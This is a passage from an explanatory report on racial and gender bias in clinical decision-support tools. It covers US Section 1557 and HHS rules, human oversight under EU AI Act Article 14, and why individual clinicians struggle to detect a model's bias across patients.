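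The argument for using race in alerts is that doctors respond to a neutral message with the same judgement that produced the gap. If they find a suggestion of cardiology more plausible for White patients, showing it for every patient could widen the gap. Viswanadham and colleagues write that race-conscious alerts may have value because medicine has made so little progress on racial inequity, but they recommend measures that apply to all patients, since acting directly on race risks reinforcing inequities.

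The Johns Hopkins checklist weakens the case for using race, because the gap there seems to have closed after doctors had to answer the same questions about every patient. But clot prevention has a recommended treatment for each level of risk, while the choice between cardiology and general medicine depends more on the doctor's judgement. The Boston hospital could have tested the alternatives by showing the message for a random selection of heart failure patients of every race, including the sentence about unequal access for some and omitting it for others.

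### From fixed rules to learned models

The tools in these studies mostly follow fixed rules. Viswanadham and colleagues limited their study to alerts and left out predictive tools. A hospital can read a fixed rule and check whether it makes medical sense, and the rule gives the same advice whenever the recorded facts are the same. A learned model can pick up a bias that nobody wrote into it. Rules work best where experts already agree on what to do, but hospitals often want learned models for cases where they can't write a rule. A checklist that equalises prescriptions is therefore poor evidence that an image-reading model or a language model would equalise diagnoses.

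There is less field evidence on learned models by race and gender. Doctors who used the cost-based risk score corrected only a little of its bias, and the tests of language models did not involve clinicians' treatment decisions. A recent review cited by Viswanadham and colleagues found that relatively few studies of any kind of decision support had explicitly evaluated its effect on equity. Hospitals therefore have little published evidence to guide them when they buy such a system, which makes it important who has to check it afterwards.

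### The hospital's duty in US law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule (45 CFR 92.210) that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the term covers any automated or non-automated tool that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. This includes language models and simple checklists, and Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* points out that even a paper flowchart for triage counts.

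The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors that measure" race, sex or another protected characteristic. For each such tool, they must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. Both duties have applied since 1 May 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024).

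The duty to identify tools, if read literally, would not cover some of the most important cases. The cost-based risk score did not use race as an input, and neither does a model that reads only the X-ray, although it may be able to recognise race from the image. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such tools, but a hospital that searched its software for a field called "race" would not find them. That search would find the Boston prompt, which uses race openly to narrow a gap. The duty also does not clearly cover a tool that is equally accurate for everyone but that clinicians follow less readily for one group.

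In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only to the extent that they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. HHS announced at the same time that it would keep enforcing the race protections and the remaining sex protections. A transgender patient may now have less protection under this rule if a tool or its user treats her differently because of her gender identity.

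Enforcement may nevertheless be weak. Around the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology pointed to changing policy priorities, the removal of online compliance guidance and a major reorganisation of the department. In July 2026, HHS ended *disparate-impact* liability under Title VI, an older law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whatever its purpose. According to LeadingAge, the department's regulations had previously covered discriminatory effects as well as intent. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

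The July announcement does not mention section 92.210, so the duties to identify tools and reduce risk still apply. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the change may affect how the department applies it. Compounding is rarely intentional, and a doctor may accept correct advice less often for patients with dark skin without meaning to treat them worse. Paula Stannard, director of the department's civil rights office, said HHS would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". A prompt like the one in Boston would also be legally riskier under that approach, although she was speaking in general terms.

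Hospitals will soon be entitled to less information from software developers as well. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health records that offer a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including the tool's intended patients, training data, known risks and performance. A new federal rule drops this requirement to reduce compliance costs, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Under the text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most changes take effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, and the rest on 1 January 2027. A hospital can still demand the same facts in its contract, but a small clinic may not have the bargaining power to get them.

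### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, and to disregard or override the system's output.

These obligations do not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards and national systems for assessing compliance were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that medical technologies stay within the high-risk requirements, although the industry had lobbied to satisfy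 them through existing medical-device law. AI that counts as a medical device would therefore fall under the later date. The amended law also lets the European Commission limit particular obligations where product law already gives equal protection.

Another amendment may help hospitals sooner. European data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which makes it hard to check whether a system serves ethnic groups equally. The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The European Union has now extended this permission to organisations that use the systems, reasoning that their actions can also cause bias. A hospital could use it to look for selective adherence, but the permission doesn't require it to.

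### Whether a reviewing clinician would notice

Both sets of rules leave the final decision to a clinician, and hospitals may assume that the clinician will catch a biased output. The experiments give little support for this assumption. Heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from biased X-ray models, and a warning barely helped people sorting cell images with a biased AI.

Time is another obstacle. If the New York clinicians had spent 30 seconds considering each alert, they would have needed more than three minutes per visit for alerts alone.

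Even a careful clinician with plenty of time may not notice a model's bias, because she sees one patient at a time and bias is a difference across many patients. Suppose a model misses 10% of heart attacks in men and 20% in women, and a doctor uses it for ten men and ten women with heart attacks in a year. On average, it will miss one of the men and two of the women. But in more than a third of such years, it will miss no more women than men, by chance. To notice the difference, the doctor would also have to learn the true diagnosis of every patient she had sent home. She may well catch an individual mistake, for example because a patient looks much sicker than the model's score suggests, without realizing that the model makes that mistake twice as often for women.

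A hospital group that treats 500 men and 500 women with heart attacks would expect the same model to miss 50 of the men and 100 of the women, a difference that chance would almost never produce. To detect this difference, someone has to trace the patients whose heart attacks were discovered only later and count the misses separately for men and women.
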